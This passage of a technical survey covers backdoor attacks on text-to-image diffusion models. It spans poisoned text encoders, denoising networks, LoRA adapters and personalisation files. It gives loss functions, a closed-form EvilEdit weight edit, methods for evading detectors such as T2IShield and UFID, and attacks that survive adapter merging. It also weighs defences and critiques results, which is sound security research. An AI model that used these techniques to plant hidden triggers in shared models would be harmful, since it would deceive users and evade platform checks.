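Which encoder an attacker needs to alter seems to depend on the generator. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits an encoder's weights directly instead of training a student. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that this method could turn a dog into a cat in FLUX, which has two text encoders, by altering T5-XXL alone. In Stable Diffusion 3, altering the larger CLIP encoder was enough. In 2022, an attacker could ignore which generator the victim would connect to the encoder, but that is no longer safe for an attacker who wants to replace the whole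 scene.

### Triggers made of sentence structure

A target-prompt backdoor with a one-character trigger behaves strangely in ways that a defender can look for. Someone can add, delete or rearrange words in the prompt, and the picture stays much the same as long as the trigger is there. The cross-attention layers look odd too. Each token normally has its own attention map, which records how strongly it influences each region, so "boat" and "lake" have different maps. When the trigger is present, the maps for all the tokens become similar. One way to measure this is

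F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average map. An unusually low F suggests a trigger.

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Trigger without Trace*, describes an attack designed to avoid both signs. Its trigger is a grammatical pattern: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The sun in the sky sets behind clouds" and "The cake on the table smells like chocolate" both fit the pattern. Neither contains a suspicious word, and they share little except their structure. Zhang and colleagues chose the pattern because it was rare in a large collection of real prompts, which are mostly strings of nouns.

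As before, training uses a student, a teacher and the same two kinds of loss, but the clean sentences now nearly match the trigger pattern. They are made from triggered sentences by adding, deleting or moving words. Because the student must encode them normally, it learns to respond to the exact pattern, and a small edit to the prompt switches the backdoor off. A third loss compares the statistics of the attention maps from a set of triggered prompts with those from a set of clean prompts, and is low when the two sets of maps have the same distribution.

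On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the target appeared for 97.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 97.25% for the attack by Struppek and colleagues in the same tests. Three detectors, including two versions of T2IShield, flagged 89%, 79% and 64% of prompts with a one-character trigger, but 3%, 0.5% and 0.75% of prompts with the sentence trigger. Each detector flagged prompts given to an untampered model more often than those with the sentence trigger, at rates of 10%, 6% and 15%.

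Sentence structure by itself would not have achieved this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the third loss, one of the T2IShield detectors caught nearly all the triggered prompts. When they removed the near misses, UFID, a detector that checks whether the picture survives changes to the prompt, caught all of them. A grammatical trigger does make the near misses possible, because it breaks when the words move, whereas an odd character is still there after any rearrangement. (The UFID result is less certain than the main figures suggest. The comparison with and without near misses puts detection of the full attack at 14.5%, not 0.75%, with no explanation for the difference.)

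The comparison may also be unfair to the older attack. Its FID in these tests was 72.05, against 19.08 for the clean model, while Struppek and colleagues had found a rise of only half a point. They saw such heavy damage only when they removed the utility loss or gave it far too little weight. The replication probably produced a worse encoder than the original, and a badly damaged encoder may be easier to detect.

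The sentence trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. The third loss requires the denoising network during training, so the attacker has to know which generator to prepare for, and planting one backdoor takes about 22 minutes instead of less than two. The pattern also produces some awkward English, such as "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly". A malicious prompt tool would have to rewrite the user's whole sentence to fit a grammatical pattern, whereas it can swap one letter without anyone noticing. Ordinary further training of the encoder weakened this backdoor somewhat more than the older one. After 500 steps, its success rate was 85.5%, compared with 93.75% for the older backdoor.

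Paraphrasing a prompt usually disables a trigger based on grammatical structure. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead defines the trigger by meaning, as a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene. The attacker collects several wordings of this combination, including active and passive versions, and treats their embeddings as one trigger. The attack leaves the text encoder unmodified, so the backdoor must be in a later component of the system.

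### Damage near the target

All these attacks are said to leave the output for clean prompts unchanged, and average results support the claim. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested it on clean prompts about the backdoor's target, where it is most likely to fail. They planted a target-attribute backdoor of the kind Struppek and colleagues invented, with "black and white" as the attribute, and then prompted the generator for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger. The clean model drew the cat in black and white, but the backdoored model drew it in colour.

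They call their set of measures SEMAD, for semantic alignment and drift. The drift of a prompt x is

drift(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), Ẽ(x))

so a prompt whose embedding points in the same direction as before has a drift of zero. The alignment part concerns the pictures. A clean copy of CLIP scores how well each model's picture fits the prompt, and the measure is the tampered model's score minus the clean model's, with the same starting noise for both.

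To test the black-and-white backdoor, Chen and Zhu wrote 120 related prompts by combining 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". The controls paired subjects with neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. Chen and Zhu tested backdoors for blurred pictures and for dogs similarly.

| Target of the backdoor | Mean drift of related prompts, as a multiple of controls |
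|---|---|
| Black and white | 9.43 |
| Blur | 3.17 |
| Dog | 1.50 |

A ratio can be large because the controls changed very little, so the generated images are the more important test. For the black-and-white backdoor, the CLIP scores of related prompts fell significantly more than those of the controls (t = −3.61, p < 0.001), with drops as large as 0.10 from a typical score of about 0.30. For the dog backdoor, there was no significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83).

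Chen and Zhu still argue that the dog backdoor causes severe failures for some prompts, but their numbers hardly support this. Among related prompts, the worst 5% lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 among unrelated ones. At the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. There is good evidence of damage for one style, but for objects the damage may be too small to matter.

An average over ordinary prompts hides the problem because so few of them are near the target. If one caption in 1,000 asks for a black-and-white picture, and each of those loses 0.10 in CLIP score, the average falls by only 0.0001. Struppek and colleagues reported an average embedding similarity of 0.98, but the similarity could be much lower for a handful of prompts. FID is even less likely to reveal the damage because it doesn't compare pictures with their prompts, so a good colour photograph of a cat isn't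 penalised when the user asked for black and white.

The drift probably happens partly because the utility loss is an average over ordinary captions. Few of those captions mention black-and-white photographs, so training does little to preserve the encodings of such prompts while it pulls the encodings of triggered prompts towards them.

Chen and Zhu explain the drift geometrically. Write Δ(x) for the change in the embedding of x, x₀ for the target text, and δ for a small change in wording. Then, approximately,

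Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J·δ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the change varies as the wording moves away from the target. They argue that the target text itself barely moves, because training pulls other prompts towards it, while the area around it stretches to make room. A large J means that related wordings can move a lot even though the target text does not. Their measurements agree with this for black and white, where the drift was more sensitive to small changes in wording and mostly followed a few directions. They suggest that styles suffer more than objects because many different prompts share one direction for a style, so bending that direction affects a cat, a city and a cake alike.

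Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder on general captions left the CLIP scores nearly unchanged, so training alone doesn't cause this loss of alignment. Textual inversion, which plants a backdoor by learning the vector for one new token while the encoder's other weights stay frozen, also changed the scores very little. This is expected, because a prompt without the new token passes through the same weights as before. Nightshade, which poisons training data, did cause a similar loss of alignment in prompts close to its target.

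A tester can look for this drift without knowing the trigger. Someone with a clean copy of the encoder could compare its embeddings for thousands of styles and objects with the suspect encoder's, without generating any pictures, and see which have moved. This might reveal a black-and-white backdoor but miss one for dogs. Chen and Zhu did not test encoders from newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.

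Repair is harder. Defences such as T2IShield and PEPPER focus on the trigger, and one form of repair edits the model until the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the embeddings of all other prompts roughly as the attacker left them, so the cat would still come out in colour. They give no experimental result for this. They propose realigning the encoder with a clean one over a wide range of prompts. An owner who has the clean encoder could use it instead, unless the tampered copy contains fine-tuning they want to keep.

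## Backdoors in the denoising network

The denoising network holds 859 million of the 1,066 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to *BadBlocks*. It also runs at every step of generation, so an attacker can interfere in many places and at many moments. The earliest attacks on it put the trigger in the starting noise.

### Triggers in the starting noise

A denoising network learns from pictures that its trainers have mixed with noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

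x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest. At the highest level almost nothing remains of any picture, and all of them have turned into the same kind of noise, with values spread around zero. Generation runs this process backwards. Noise around zero could have come from any training picture, so different draws of noise lead to different results.

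BadDiffusion, the attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models*, teaches the network a second process alongside the normal one. In some training examples, the target replaces x₀ and a trigger pattern r enters the mixture. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), a study of defences, gives the formula as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · target + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The weights of the target and the trigger add up to 1, so the trigger fades in as the target fades out. When √ᾱ_t is 0.8, the mixture contains 0.8 of the target, 0.2 of the trigger and 0.6 of the noise. At the highest noise level, the target has disappeared and the noise is centered on the trigger r instead of zero.

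To generate an image, the tampered network reverses whichever process the starting noise belongs to. If the noise is spread around r, each step removes a little noise and a little of the trigger. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* calls this a "trigger shift" and notes that the finished image no longer contains the trigger. The random part of the noise differs between runs but has little effect on the result, because every triggered training example came from the same picture.

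A trigger can work even when it is faint compared with the noise. Suppose it adds 0.5 to each of 100 values, each with a standard deviation of 1. No single value looks odd, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the trigger shifts it by five standard deviations. A network that combines information from the whole region can easily detect this shift.

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) uses a different mixture. It gives the trigger a weight of √(1 − ᾱ_t), the weight the noise normally has, and multiplies the noise by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The starting point is therefore a noisy version of the trigger. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) compares typical triggers for the two attacks. BadDiffusion stamps a small pattern, such as a pair of glasses, into the noise, while TrojDiff blends in a whole picture, such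 as one of Hello Kitty.

Lin and colleagues tried BadDiffusion and TrojDiff on a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, with a picture of a cat as the target. The mean squared error between the output and the target was 0.02 for BadDiffusion and 0.07 for TrojDiff, where zero would be a perfect copy. Reproducing one tiny picture is much easier than controlling a system like Stable Diffusion, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on text-to-image models.

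### Other samplers and text triggers

The network only estimates noise. A separate rule, the sampler, uses each estimate to calculate the next, cleaner latent. Some samplers add randomness at every step, while others are deterministic and often need only 15 to 30 steps. An attacker who uploads a model can't know which sampler a user will choose.

The choice of sampler matters for a noise trigger because the network's estimate has to include a correction that removes the trigger. In the continuous-time formulation, a random sampler multiplies the estimate by g², where g is the strength of the noise at that moment, and a deterministic sampler multiplies it by ½g². The deterministic sampler therefore needs a correction twice as large. If a network trained for the random sampler were used with the deterministic one, it would remove only about half of the trigger.

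*VillanDiffusion* (2023) describes the attack in these continuous terms, which lets the attacker calculate the correction for either type of sampler. *TERD* (2024) summarises the process as adding H(t)·r to the picture at each moment, where r is the trigger and H integrates to 1 over the whole process, so the final noise contains exactly one full copy of the trigger.

*BadBlocks* reran VillanDiffusion with six sampler settings and reported success rates between 97% and 99%. These figures need checking because one row of the results may have been copied by mistake: except for one FID value, it is identical to a row for BadDiffusion, even in memory use to the nearest megabyte.

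In VillanDiffusion's text version, the network learns to produce the target image from any starting noise whenever a caption contains the trigger. Lin and colleagues planted this backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "latte coffee" as the trigger. The triggered images were almost exact copies of the target, with an error of 0.001, but the FID on clean prompts was a rather poor 28.8. They trained the model on captioned pictures of faces, which may have made it worse at everything else. Planting the backdoor took about 29 hours.

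### BadT2I

A fixed picture is easy for a user to notice. Zhai, Dong and colleagues wanted subtler control in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023). They argued that noise triggers had only been shown to work without prompts, and that tampering with the text encoder gives an attacker limited control over the image. Their attack, BadT2I, retrains the denoising network, with separate versions for patches, objects and styles.

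As with the encoder attack, there is a frozen clean copy and a copy that learns, but they now have to agree on noise estimates instead of embeddings. Write ε̂ for the frozen network and ε_θ for the one in training. For objects and styles, the backdoor loss has the form

L(backdoor) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c(trigger)) − ε̂(x_t, t, c(target))‖²

Here c(·) is the embedding of a prompt. Suppose the target is a black-and-white photograph. Both networks receive the same noisy picture at the same noise level. The frozen network also receives "a black and white photo of a dog on a beach", and the other receives "a dog on a beach" with the trigger added. If their estimates agree at every noise level, the same starting noise will lead both to the same black-and-white picture.

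In the version of the attack that makes the network add an exact patch to its images, the attacker pastes the patch onto training pictures because no prompt describes it exactly. The network learns to reproduce the patch when the trigger is present.

As before, a second, regularising loss keeps the two copies in agreement on clean prompts:

L(utility) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

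The attacker doesn't need specially made pairs of texts and pictures, so Zhai and colleagues could use general collections such as LAION.

Lin and colleagues tested all three versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Target | Attack success rate | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A patch in the corner | 99.6% | 90% |
| A black-and-white photograph | 91% | 91% |
| A cat instead of a dog | 40% | 82% |

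The weak result for objects fits the earlier point about targets that conflict with the prompt.

Clean prompts still produced pictures that fitted them well, with about 84% of the details correct in each version. But Lin and colleagues found that the tampered models' pictures differed from the clean model's, with an LPIPS between 0.21 and 0.31 (identical pictures score zero). The regularising loss therefore seems better at preserving what the pictures show than their exact appearance.

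### EvilEdit

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, plant a backdoor without any training. Their method uses the fact that a prompt affects the picture only through the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. The network calculates these by multiplying the text embedding c by two matrices:

K = W_k·c and V = W_v·c

If the trigger and the target have the same keys and values, the rest of the network can't distinguish them. To make "beautiful cat" produce a gun, the attacker needs a new matrix W* such that W*·c("beautiful cat") is close to W·c("gun"). The attack needs no pictures or captions, because the text encoder supplies both embeddings and the network can already draw a gun.

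The new matrix should also stay close to the old one. Wang and colleagues minimise

‖W*·c(trigger) − W·c(target)‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term pulls the trigger towards the target, and the second penalises changes to the matrix. Since the expression is quadratic, it has a single minimum, and calculus gives it as a formula:

W* = W + [W·c(target) − W·c(trigger)] · c(trigger)ᵀ / (‖c(trigger)‖² + λ)

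As an example with two-dimensional embeddings, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged, and let λ be almost zero. The trigger "beautiful cat" has the embedding (1, 1), and the target "gun" has (1, −1). The target minus the trigger is (0, −2), and the squared length of the trigger is 2. The formula therefore adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (−1, −1) to W, so W* has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

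| Text | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "beautiful cat" | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| "gun" | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| "beautiful" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| "cat" | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

"Beautiful cat" now gives the same result as "gun". The result for "gun" hasn't changed, because its embedding is at right angles to the trigger's. But "beautiful" alone also produces a gun, and "cat" has lost its meaning. With λ = 2, the edit would be half as large and the trigger would move only halfway, to (1, 0).

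To prevent such side effects, Wang and colleagues add the words of the trigger phrase to a whitelist, which penalises any change in their keys and values. The whitelist can't work perfectly in the example because the trigger's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of "beautiful" and "cat". A matrix that preserves the keys and values of both words must also preserve those of the phrase. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the encoder gives "cat" a different vector when it follows "beautiful", so an edit can change the phrase's keys and values without changing those of the separate words much.

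Wang and colleagues report that planting one backdoor takes less than a second on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the weights, with success rates of up to 100%. Lin and colleagues found much lower rates when they used the method to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat instead of a dog. The attack succeeded 61% of the time according to GPT-4o and 37% according to an image classifier. The preservation rate for the rest of the prompt's contents was 85%. The edit took longer in their tests, but still only 17 seconds.

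The target can also be a particular picture. The attacker then uses textual inversion to find an embedding for it, so this variant does need an example of the target. In a more ordinary example from Wang and colleagues, "stop sign" produces a speed limit sign. If a company used such pictures to train a system to recognise road signs without checking them first, a car using that system could misread signs.

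Later attacks continue in this direction. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) edits models so that harmless concepts produce violent or pornographic pictures that still look natural and coherent. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) again targets the calculation of keys and values.

### How little of the network has to change

EvilEdit needs only a small edit because it redirects words to things the network can already draw. Teaching the network a fixed picture may require a much larger change. BadT2I retrains all 859 million weights of the denoising network, and VillanDiffusion's text version also retrains the text encoder.

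*BadBlocks* describes an attack that retrains only 18 million parameters. The denoising network in older versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. Its first blocks shrink the latent to a coarse summary, and its last blocks, the upsampling blocks, enlarge it again. The attack changes some layers in the upsampling blocks and freezes everything else. The final upsampling block was especially important.

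The experiments used three models, with fixed pictures as targets. SSIM measures how similar the output is to the target and equals 1 when the two are identical.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID before | FID after | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 | 0.71 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 | 0.81 |

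An SSIM of 0.69 suggests that the output is a recognisable version of the target but not an exact copy, so the success rates near 100% must count outputs that differ somewhat from the target. The attack also worked poorly on detailed targets when few training examples contained the backdoor, because a single block has a limited ability to reproduce a picture.

Retraining more blocks didn't make the backdoor stronger and sometimes made it weaker. Retraining only one kind of layer within a block wasn't enough. The paper is less clear about the smallest combination of layers that works. The text says normalisation and transformer layers are sufficient, with some loss of image quality, while a caption says the attack needs at least the ResNet and transformer layers.

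The attack used about 30% of the memory and 20% of the time that BadT2I needed, so someone with an ordinary gaming computer could run it. Its advantage over tampering with the encoder is doubtful, because the comparison lists 3.2 hours for one round of training with Struppek and colleagues' method, but Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor of that type in under five minutes.

Changing so few blocks also makes the backdoor harder to see in the attention maps. One of the T2IShield detectors averages the maps from all the blocks, so normal maps from the frozen blocks dilute the abnormal ones. In tests with five text triggers, the detector caught 94% to 97% of triggered prompts when the attacker retrained the model in the usual way, but only 9% to 11% when the attacker changed only selected blocks. A detector that examined each block separately might do better.

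### The denoising steps that matter

An attacker does not need to focus equally on every noise level (time step). *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that only a limited subset of time steps is critical to planting a backdoor, and that the training signal accumulates abnormally in certain weights. Its attack, STEBA, uses both findings to plant backdoors up to 15 times faster and with 82% less memory. This supports the findings of *BadBlocks*, though the two papers are not fully independent because Yu Pan is an author of both.

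STEBA is also comparatively hard to detect. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tested four earlier detectors on five attacks, and each detector was least accurate on STEBA. Even STEDF, the detector that Pan and colleagues designed alongside STEBA, did worst on that attack, classifying about 89% of prompts correctly.

A backdoor's effects on a generation depend on the kind of trigger. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly individual neurons responded to triggered and clean inputs. In a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor, some neurons responded much more strongly to the triggered noise at the start, but the difference then faded, as one would expect if the network gradually removes the trigger. In a Stable Diffusion model with a text trigger, the differences became clearer as the generation went on. The prompt is present at every step, and each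 altered step changes the latent passed to the next.

The same September 2026 study expresses this accumulation as a bound. Let e_t be the difference between the triggered and clean generations after t steps, and δ_t the change that the backdoor adds at that step. Then

‖e_{t+1}‖ ≤ L_t‖e_t‖ + ‖δ_t‖

where L_t is the most that a normal step can magnify an existing difference. If L_t is always 1.1, a difference from step 10 could be 45 times as large by step 50. If it is always 0.9, the difference must shrink to 1.5% of its original size or less. The bound only limits how far the difference can grow, so whether it does grow is a matter for experiment.

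In one such experiment, the study divided the 50 steps of a generation into three parts and tried to detect BadT2I prompts from each. Steps 16 to 30 gave the best results and steps 1 to 15 the worst. The proposed explanation is that the trigger has not yet had much effect in the early steps, while in the late steps clean generations vary so much that they partly hide its effect. Although the backdoor is easiest to detect in the middle steps, the changes that matter most for the final picture could happen earlier, when they are small.

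Attackers have started to exploit the timing of the denoising process. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) confines the malicious shift to a particular time in the process instead of putting a pattern in the input noise. *Watch Your Step* (Huang, Son and Xiong, 2026) injects hidden information through the timestep embedding, the vector that tells the network which noise level it is working on. A defender who inspects only the prompt and the starting noise would miss both attacks.

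### Compared with tampering in the encoder

Besides swapping components, a user can compare each component's output with that of a clean copy. The table covers cases where the attacker has altered only one of the two components.

| Test | Backdoor in the text encoder | Backdoor in the denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prompt embeddings with a clean encoder's | They differ | They are identical |
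| Compare noise estimates for the same embedding and latent | They are identical | They differ |
| Install a clean text encoder | The backdoor disappears | The backdoor remains |
| Install a clean denoising network | The backdoor remains | The backdoor disappears |

The drift that Chen and Zhu measured would therefore be zero for every prompt if the backdoor were in the denoising network. The backdoor could still have side effects on clean prompts, as the example with "beautiful" shows, but a tester would have to look for them in the noise estimates or the pictures.

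Attention maps are less useful for locating the backdoor, because what they show depends heavily on the target. Lin and colleagues found that the maps for different words became alike when VillanDiffusion produced its fixed picture, just as they do when a tampered encoder replaces the whole prompt. With EvilEdit, the maps remained distinct, and the word "dog" was linked to the region with the cat. Yet T2IShield, which relies on these maps, classified about 85% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit in the September 2026 tests, almost the same as for the encoder attack. The maps may contain a sign too weak for people to notice.

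EvilEdit leaves a clearer trace in the weights. In the formula above, the difference W* − W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, and the row is proportional to the trigger's embedding. Someone with a clean copy of the model could subtract the matrices and compare the row with the embeddings of common phrases, which might reveal the trigger. But the whitelist would distort the row, and ordinary fine-tuning would add other changes that make it hard to isolate.

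Fine-tuning is also more likely to affect a backdoor in the denoising network, since people often retrain that part to teach a generator a new style or subject. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, though. Wang and colleagues still measured attack success rates of up to 90% after training all the weights for another 1,500 steps.

Swapping components is less decisive when the attacker has changed both, as VillanDiffusion's text version does, because replacing one may only weaken the backdoor. The result also depends on the replacement encoder. EvilEdit's matrix pushes an embedding towards the target in proportion to its overlap with the trigger's original embedding. If a user installs a lightly fine-tuned encoder whose embedding for "beautiful cat" has the same length as the old one and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, the push is still 90% as strong. An encoder with completely different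 embeddings would disable the trigger, but the denoising network would also fail to follow the rest of the prompt.

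## Poisoned adapters and poisoned training data

The attacks on the text encoder and the denoising network work only if the victim installs a large tampered component. Many people who use image generators instead keep a base model they trust and add small files that let it produce a new character, object or style. Companies also train existing models further on pictures from the web. An attacker can poison these files or pictures without supplying the model itself.

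### Binding a phrase to the wrong object

Personalisation methods teach a generator about one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. The user pairs the photographs with an invented name like "[V] dog", and "[V] dog on a beach" then produces that dog. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that four to six photographs of the wrong object are enough to turn personalisation into an attack. If the photographs paired with "[V] dog" show a pink backpack, the model learns to draw the backpack for that phrase.

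They compared two personalisation methods. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the tokenizer's vocabulary and learns a vector for it, without changing the denoising network. DreamBooth keeps the vocabulary and text encoder as they are and retrains the denoising network to respond differently to existing tokens.

With Textual Inversion, an attacker can register an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful car" as a single new entry, so the phrase gets its own number instead of one for each word. In the sample pictures, "beautiful car" produced a particular dog, while "beautiful" and "car" still worked normally on their own. A made-up word registered by itself could change how other objects in the prompt looked. When "[V]" stood for a particular can, "[V] car" produced cars with the can's texture.

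Backdoors are less reliable with DreamBooth than with Textual Inversion because DreamBooth's trigger shares tokens with ordinary prompts. The model has to generate a dog for "[V] car" and still generate a car for "car", and the output is sometimes a dog and sometimes a car. Huang and colleagues tested five target objects with two triggers. Textual Inversion succeeded at least 99% of the time in every case, while DreamBooth succeeded between 44% and 99% of the time with "[V] car" and between 89% and 100% with "[V] fridge".

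Poisoning with DreamBooth also damaged the models' output on ordinary prompts so badly that the result barely counts as a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues prompted the poisoned models for a plain backpack, without the trigger, CLIP recognised a backpack in only 9% of the pictures on average, compared with 98% for the clean model and 99% for models poisoned with Textual Inversion.

The success rates don't measure whether the attack produces the specific target it is meant to produce. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker would rather generate one particular politician than an arbitrary person, and that personalisation makes this possible. But their evaluation only checked whether a picture looked more like the trigger's ordinary class or the target's class, so a picture of the wrong dog would still count as a success.

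They also think the backdoor would be hard to find, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which are new. This seems too pessimistic. Anyone with the original vocabulary can compare the two and find the added entries, although an innocent personalised model will have new entries too.

### Adapters that still work as advertised

The most popular kind of add-on is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each layer it adapts, the file contains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a change to the layer's weights W. The model then runs with

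W + α·B·A

where α is a strength that the user sets, usually between 0 and 1. In a layer with 768 × 768 weights, an unrestricted change would need 589,824 numbers. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns (a rank of 8), they contain 12,288 numbers between them, about 2% as many. The files are therefore small enough to share easily, and the most popular have hundreds of thousands of downloads. Most come with a word that switches on the advertised style or character. Sharing sites call this a "trigger word", but it is public and harmless, so "activation word" is clearer here.

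A LoRA adapter can easily hold a backdoor that redirects a single phrase, because EvilEdit's basic change to a matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which is a LoRA of rank 1. It is harder to plant the backdoor in an adapter that also does something people want.

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first tried training a car adapter on a mixture of ordinary pictures labelled "car" and pictures of the target, such as a cat, labelled "cool car". Although 30% of the pictures were poisoned, "cool car" produced the target only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on Stable Diffusion XL.

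Their explanation is that "car" and "cool car" have very similar embeddings, and a low-rank change tends to treat similar embeddings alike. The ordinary and poisoned pictures pull the adapter's weights in different directions, so it learns neither association well. They call this a semantic conflict.

Their attack, MasqLoRA, gets around the conflict by moving the trigger's embedding. For poisoned samples, it adds this loss to the usual one:

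L = (1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_benign)²

Here s_target is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding, with the adapter loaded, and the clean embedding of "cat", and s_benign is the same measure for "car". Suppose these start at 0.3 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.49 + 3.61 = 4.10. If training moves the trigger's embedding exactly onto that of "cat", and "cat" has a similarity of, say, 0.3 to "car", the loss falls to 0 + 1.69 = 1.69. It can reach zero only if the embeddings of "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions. Once the trigger's embedding is close to that of "cat", the denoising network needs little further training, because it can already draw cats.

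MasqLoRA also gives more weight to the poisoned samples at high noise levels, where the network determines the overall layout of a picture. This made the target clearer, up to a point.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that, with the trigger, 99.8% of pictures showed the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. On clean prompts, the CLIP score was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a car adapter without the backdoor. But when Lyu and colleagues gave the new loss too much weight, "car" by itself began to produce cats.

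The test was probably easy. Lyu and colleagues generated all the triggered pictures from a single prompt, "a photo of a cool car", 5,000 times for each of three targets. In the same comparison, EvilEdit's success rate was 98% and BadT2I's was 75%, both far higher than in the dog-to-cat tests by Lin and colleagues. The plainly poisoned adapter was also at a disadvantage because it had 15 million weights, compared with MasqLoRA's 28 million. But size can't fully explain the difference, because MasqLoRA's own success rate was low when Lyu and colleagues removed the new loss.

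A second test hid violent, sexual and otherwise disturbing content in adapters for six artistic styles. Success rates were between 75% and 88%. The trigger was "high-quality", which people often add to prompts. Such an adapter would quickly upset its users, so it suits vandalism better than an attack meant to stay hidden.

People often load several adapters at once. With four MasqLoRA adapters loaded together, the object backdoors still worked 91.6% of the time, but the success rate of the style backdoors fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. The CLIP scores of clean pictures also fell, from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. A user might well notice the worse pictures and remove an adapter without suspecting a backdoor.

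### Backdoors that survive merging

Users also merge adapters into new ones and upload the results, which could spread a backdoor to people who have never seen the original file. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) designed the attack PoisonLoRA for this situation. In one version, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" adds a Nike logo, and in another a common word adds a phishing link. The attacker starts from a popular adapter, trains a copy to give the same noise estimates as the original, and adds the backdoor using fewer than 20 pictures. A further version produces content that the sharing site prohibits when given a secret password. It redirects the password's keys and values much as EvilEdit does, and needs no pictures.

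The attacker can't know which base model a user will choose or what else the adapter will end up merged with. PoisonLoRA prepares for this by training the backdoor to tolerate small changes in the weights. At each step it first moves the adapter's weights by

δ = ρ·∇L/‖∇L‖

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and ρ is the length of the move. It then calculates the correction at that worse position and applies it to the original weights. Training in this way favours weights whose neighbours also work, so an unforeseen change is less likely to break the backdoor.

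Across 20 combinations of adapter and target, success rates were between 85% and 100%. Chen and colleagues then merged an adapter that inserts a phishing link with a harmless one:

| Weight of poisoned to harmless adapter | Success without activation words | Success with both activation words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 83% | 99% |
| 1 : 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29% | 73% |

The backdoor is strongest when people use the merged adapter as intended. Merging can also activate a backdoor without its trigger. After merging, one backdoor produced sexual content in 4% to 10% of images from clean prompts, a high rate for an attack meant to stay hidden.

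Chen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the user's choice of strength, but their results are mixed. In tests with one adapter, success for three of the four targets rose from almost nothing at a strength of 0.5 to over 90% at 1.0. Someone who turns the adapter down to get a subtler style would nearly disable the backdoor. The attacker could double the weights before uploading the file, but this would exaggerate the advertised style for everyone else.

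They uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib, two large sharing sites, and both accepted them. The sites compare files to catch reposts and check preview images, but do not inspect the weights for hidden functions. (The uploads were private and the researchers deleted them afterwards, so the test doesn't show how long a public one would last.)

### A backdoor in two halves

Each of the adapters above contains a complete backdoor. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, CBACT2I, that splits the backdoor between a text encoder and a denoising network. It targets developers who assemble a generator from separate downloads, such as an encoder that understands anime terms and a network that draws in a popular style.

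The two halves communicate through a marker. When a prompt contains the trigger, the tampered encoder produces almost the normal embedding, but replaces its first vector with a fixed one that no ordinary prompt would produce. The tampered network has learned to draw the target when it receives the marker. A clean encoder never produces the marker, and a clean network has never learned what to do with it. (Since CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, the trigger would presumably have to come right at the start of the prompt.)

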